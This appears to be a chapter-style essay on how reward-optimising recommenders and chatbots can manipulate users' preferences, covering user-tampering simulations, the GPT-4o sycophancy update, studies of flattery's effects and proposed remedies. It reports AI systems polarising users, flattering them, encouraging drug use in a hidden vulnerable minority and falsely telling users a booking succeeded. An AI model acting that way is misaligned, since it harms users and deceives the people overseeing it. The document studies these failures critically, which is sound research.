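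A designer can check whether a preference is settled by repeating each question in different words and on different days. If someone's answers mostly agree, the system can reasonably treat them as a preference. If the answers are evenly split, the person probably needs to see what each option involves before the system relies on any of them. A preference may be settled in one area and not in another. *Vision* (2026) suggests that an assistant should become less certain when a user enters an unfamiliar situation, and repeat an old question only if there is evidence that the preference has changed.

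*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to help people quickly reach situations where they have many choices, without trying to infer their goal. For example, a coding assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. An adviser working this way might ask both landlords for more time and arrange for the couple to visit both flats on a weekday morning. This avoids acting on a preference that doesn't exist yet, but the couple still have to choose and may want help with that too. Any further question could draw their attention to the garden or the commute, and so affect which flat they end up wanting.

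## Rewards that can be raised by changing the person

A system whose reward depends on a person's reactions can earn more by serving the person better or by changing them into someone who is easier to serve. For example, an adviser who has three garden flats to let and earns a bonus for satisfied clients has a reason to praise gardens to a couple, whether or not the couple likes gardens. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them.

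### How planning ahead creates the motive

Suppose that a news service earns a reward from a reader's engagement with each story. Dry news earns 0.5 every time. Sensational news earns 0.4 at first, but the first such story shifts the reader's taste, and after that each one earns 0.9. Over three stories, the returns are:

dry news: 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5

sensational news: 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.2

A system that considers only the next story picks dry news. A system that plans three steps ahead picks sensational news, because it loses 0.1 now and gains 0.4 on each later story. Only heavy discounting would change this, since the sensational plan earns more whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.21 (where γ + γ² = 0.25). The news recommender DRN used a discount factor of 0.4.

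The system can learn this plan without any concept of taste, just by detecting that readers click more after a few sensational stories. Reinforcement learning is good at detecting delayed effects like this. The reward also has no term for the change in readers' taste, so it doesn't penalize plans that cause one.

### Experiments with simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning system would find such a plan. (Charles Evans is a different person from the Evans who studied slow judgments.) They say a recommender exploits *user tampering* if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

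Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender shows a simulated user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user initially clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Every post from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

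Tampering could earn more clicks. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to push the strong left user to the maximum, where the chance of a click on a left-wing post is 0.75 instead of 0.4. Showing only left-wing posts earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average, while showing eight right-wing posts and then 22 left-wing ones earns about 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

The trained policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mainly posts from the other side, and the second half showing posts from the user's own side. It did the same with partisan users who were not part of its training. It did not use this polarising strategy on the centrist user, whose preferences its choices could not change.

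Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simple rule that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever source had earned the most. This rule earned a similar total reward with little deliberate polarisation, but repeated runs of reinforcement learning still produced the tampering policy. Tampering therefore added very little reward, which suggests that a designer might be able to prevent it without losing much reward. The experiment trained on only five user profiles and used a form of reinforcement learning without a neural network, chosen because it reliably finds the best policy.

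*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. The method trains a neural network on records of what past users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences, then simulates how they would change under the new recommender.

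The next step is to decide which preference changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points they consider fairly safe instead of trying to define a bad shift. These are the preferences the user started with and those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The system then scores each chosen item by the user's current preferences and by each reference. An item that suits only the altered preferences scores badly by both references.

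The test used simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever is convenient to want, given what the recommender offers. The table shows total scores over a session. The penalised policies learned to maximise the sum of the three scores, while the unpenalised policies learned to maximise only the first score.

| Policy | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
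|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term policy got the most engagement, but its value to users, judged by their original preferences, was slightly below zero. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would probably matter to a company that depends on advertising.

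In these results, the system had access to the true rules governing the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues replaced those rules with the learned model, the penalised policy still did far better than the unpenalised one on the three scores combined (15.5 against 3.4). The learned model ranked the two policies correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one, putting its combined score at 7.2 instead of 3.4.

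A penalty of this kind also reduces the planner's incentive to change the person, but may not remove it. In the news example, suppose the reader's taste would not have changed under random recommendations. With equal weights on the three scores, sensational news totals 2.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 4.6 and dry news totals 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, so the planner still chooses sensational news.

### Whether real recommenders change preferences

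Both experiments are simulations, and in both the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations change people. The experiments show that a learning system will exploit such a rule if it exists, but not that real readers follow it. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated recommenders that received rewards for deliberately moving users' political views. Sparr likewise says the thesis doesn't prove that this is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

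In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm moved users' political opinions, which supports worries about deployed systems, but earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. Neither result shows whether a system learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. X's feed could have moved opinions as a side effect of promoting posts that get replies.

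Most ranking formulas count only immediate reactions, so they don't reward planning to change users. But a formula that happens to make users easier to satisfy will tend to win the tests a company uses to choose between formulas, and the company may never learn why. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite work by Krueger and colleagues on a similar incentive in a training method that compares many learning systems and keeps the best.

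To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to recommenders with short and long horizons, and measure what those people want without using clicks. A platform could run this experiment, but outsiders mostly can't.

### Language models that learn from users' approval

A chatbot can influence its users more directly than a feed can, because it writes its own content and can adapt it to each person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a language model on its users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

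In one setting, users described a harmful habit and gave good ratings if the model encouraged it. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence. In another, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

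The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the first setting vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise them from cues in their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and the others approve only of good advice:

| Behaviour | Average approval |
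|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 |
| Advise everyone well | 0.98 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable users | 1.00 |

Only the third policy gets the maximum, so training continues towards it even when overall approval is already 98%. This policy is also hard to detect. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. In the experiment, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of flattery and toxic language.

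The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training set helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

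Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and they admit that one of their four settings, in which users enjoy a harmful activity and then rate the model more highly, is unrealistic. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI reported a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier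 version the next day.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and its use of recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of w and the main one has 1 − w, the totals are:

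frank answer: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

Flattery earns the higher reward once w is above one third. Two new signals that both favour flattery this much, each with a weight of 0.2, would pass separate tests, but flattery would earn the higher reward when both are used because their combined weight is 0.4.

The checks before release also relied on approval. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation measured sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence against the update, and OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when the figures looked good.

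This is the company's own early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Still, the episode shows that approval can distort both the training and the test meant to catch its errors.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if users came to dislike flattery over time.

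### What flattery does to people

Flattery was common before and after this update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they were not at fault. Reddit voters can be mistaken, but disagreement this frequent and one-sided is hard to explain as independent judgment.

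In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A system that learns from such ratings will learn to flatter. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later reported similar effects on people's willingness to make amends in three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science*.

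A flattering model can mislead people without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes flattery as a bias in the selection of evidence people see. In its experiment, people tried to work out a rule that generated sequences of numbers. Among those who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, though individuals varied widely. According to the paper, random examples showed people numbers that fitted the true rule but not their guess, while a flattering model did not.

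All these effects come from single sessions, but in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a control group had none. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group's willingness to ask the AI for advice moved 0.37 points closer to their willingness to ask friends and family, on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with them.

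This is closer to a preference shift than anything in the recommender simulations, because real people's views about whom to turn to depended on which system they had used. But the effects are small, and Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship. They also instructed the model to flatter, so the study shows how flattery affects people but not that training led the model to flatter.

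The study gives reason to doubt that rewarding long-term satisfaction would solve the problem. Throughout the three weeks, people found the flattering version more helpful than the others and felt better after talking to it, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. A reward based on three weeks of ratings would have favoured it as strongly as one based on a single day. Their satisfaction with other people suffered, but ratings of a chatbot don't measure that.

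Letting users choose doesn't help much either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the online discussions studied expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's flattery and about 10% were positive about it. Some users defended its constant validation by comparing it to an accepted technique in psychotherapy.

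Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them protects them only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly logical user who suspects flattery but doesn't know how much of it there is. This user becomes confident in a false belief much less often than one who trusts the chatbot, but it still happens. Moderate flattery can be harder to guard against than constant flattery because it is harder to notice.

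### Ways to reduce the motive

The simplest remedy is a short planning horizon. In the news example, a one-step learner gains nothing by giving up 0.1 now, so it picks dry news. A short horizon removes the incentive to change the reader, but the reader may still change. If the learner shows one sensational story as an experiment, the reader's taste shifts, and from then on the learner picks sensational news because 0.9 is more than 0.5. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the one-step policy pushed users towards the same preferences as the long-term policy, though less strongly.

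Short horizons give even less protection against flattery, which is rewarded immediately. Williams and colleagues found the harmful behaviours they report with horizons of one or two steps. They saw no significant increase in these behaviours with horizons of up to ten steps, possibly because training became unstable. Short horizons also remove the benefits of planning, such as avoiding clickbait that drives readers away later.

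Designers can also penalise a new policy for departing from one they trust, as they do in RLHF, but this also discourages changes that would correct the trusted policy's faults. The model that Williams and colleagues started from already agreed too readily with users' political views, and a penalty for moving away from it would have helped to preserve that tendency. A penalty on the average distance between the policies also does little to prevent harm to a small group. If the new policy differs by 5 units for 2% of users and is otherwise identical, the average distance is only 0.1.

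*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a more precise approach, which leaves the policy free to change but excludes any reward it earns by influencing the user. The designer draws a diagram of causes and effects and marks some parts as delicate, meaning that the system should not use them as a means to an end. For example, a story can affect the reward directly, when the reader clicks on it, or indirectly, by changing the reader's taste and so leading to later clicks. If the designer marks taste as delicate, training counts only the direct effect.

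In the news example, the designer computes each story's reward as if the reader's taste had not changed. Three sensational stories then earn 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and dry news earns 1.5, so even a long-term planner picks dry news. RLHS uses a similar idea when it keeps the adviser's words out of the simulated consequences.

Computing what the reward would have been is difficult because it requires a model of the reader's taste, which nobody observes directly, and of how that taste would have developed without the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the system. A system that scores its recommendations by an old model of that user will keep showing very little politics. And although changing the reader no longer raises the reward, the reward does not penalize it, so the system may still change them by accident.

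Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the work instead. One component would predict, without planning ahead, what users currently like, and reinforcement learning would serve only other interests, such as those of content producers. They have not tested this, and producers' interests may also be easier to serve if users change.

### Learning a reward without steering it

The motive takes another form when a system learns its reward function while acting, as in an assistance game, because the system may be able to influence which reward function it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* and identify two conditions that prevent it.

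Suppose that a news assistant gives a reader with no stated preference an even chance of wanting short stories or long ones. Short stories are easy to write well, so a short story earns 1 if the assistant has concluded that the reader wants short ones, and a long story earns 0.6 if it has concluded the opposite. The wrong kind earns 0. If the assistant asks a neutral question and readers answer truthfully, it earns

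0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

on average. It could instead ask, "You're busy, so shall I keep it short?" Suppose that everyone who wants short stories says yes, and so do 80% of those who want long ones. Then 90% of readers say yes, and an assistant that takes the answer at face value earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

It gains by asking the leading question, although more readers get the wrong stories.

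A learning process is *unriggable* if the system's actions can't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. The process above is riggable because the assistant can raise the chance of concluding "short" from 50% to 90% by changing its question. A process is *uninfluenceable* if it treats everything the system observes as evidence about facts that its actions can't alter. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse also holds if the range of possible environments is rich enough.

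An uninfluenceable assistant would take into account that its leading question produces many false answers. When a reader says yes, the probability that they really want a short story is only 0.5/0.9, or 56%. The assistant would still write a short story, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 = 0.5 from these readers. The 10% who say no all want long stories and add 0.06. The total of 0.56 is well below the 0.8 from the neutral question, so the assistant now does better by asking the neutral one.

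This requires the designer to know how people respond to leading questions, which is a difficult but ordinary research problem. It also requires the reader to have had a preference before anyone asked. If the question creates the preference, the assistant has no earlier one to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans identify a related obstacle for recommenders. Several proposed protections against tampering with a reward function assume that the user's hidden preferences don't affect what the system observes next, but a recommender learns about its users from observations that those preferences do affect.

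### Which preferences should count

The remedies that score stories by the reader's original taste assume that this taste is the right standard. Suppose the news service offers a series explaining economics, which earns 0.3 for the first part because it is difficult and 0.9 for each later part, once the reader has learned enough to enjoy it. Over three parts it earns 2.1, against 1.5 for the usual stories, so a long-term planner will choose it. By the reader's original taste it earns only 0.9, so a planner using either the path-specific objective or a strong enough penalty would reject it. These figures are similar to those for sensational news, although many people would regard the change in the reader as education in the case of economics and manipulation in the case of sensational news.

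Judging a system by the user's later preferences can justify almost any change the system manages to bring about. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would score well on the usual measures of engagement as long as the user stayed engaged.

They use random recommendations to try to find a standard between the two. Ideally, they would know how someone's preferences would develop if that person could see everything on offer and choose freely among it. Nobody can collect such data, but random recommendations at least remove the system's own choices. A random selection still reflects whatever publishers produce, so if nine tenths of stories are sensational, a taste for sensational news will count as natural.

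A service could also ask people about the change itself. It could ask readers beforehand whether they would like to develop an interest in economics, and a year later whether they are glad they did. Counting only the changes they endorse both times would rule out most manipulation, but it would also rule out interests that people could not have known they would enjoy. The second answer also comes from someone the service has already influenced.

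The couple with the two flats could face this problem even with an honest adviser. They may grow to love gardening if they take the flat with the garden, or come to value their free evenings if they take the one near work, and be equally glad of the advice either way. Their later satisfaction would then support whichever flat the adviser had recommended, and they had no settled preference beforehand to judge the advice by.
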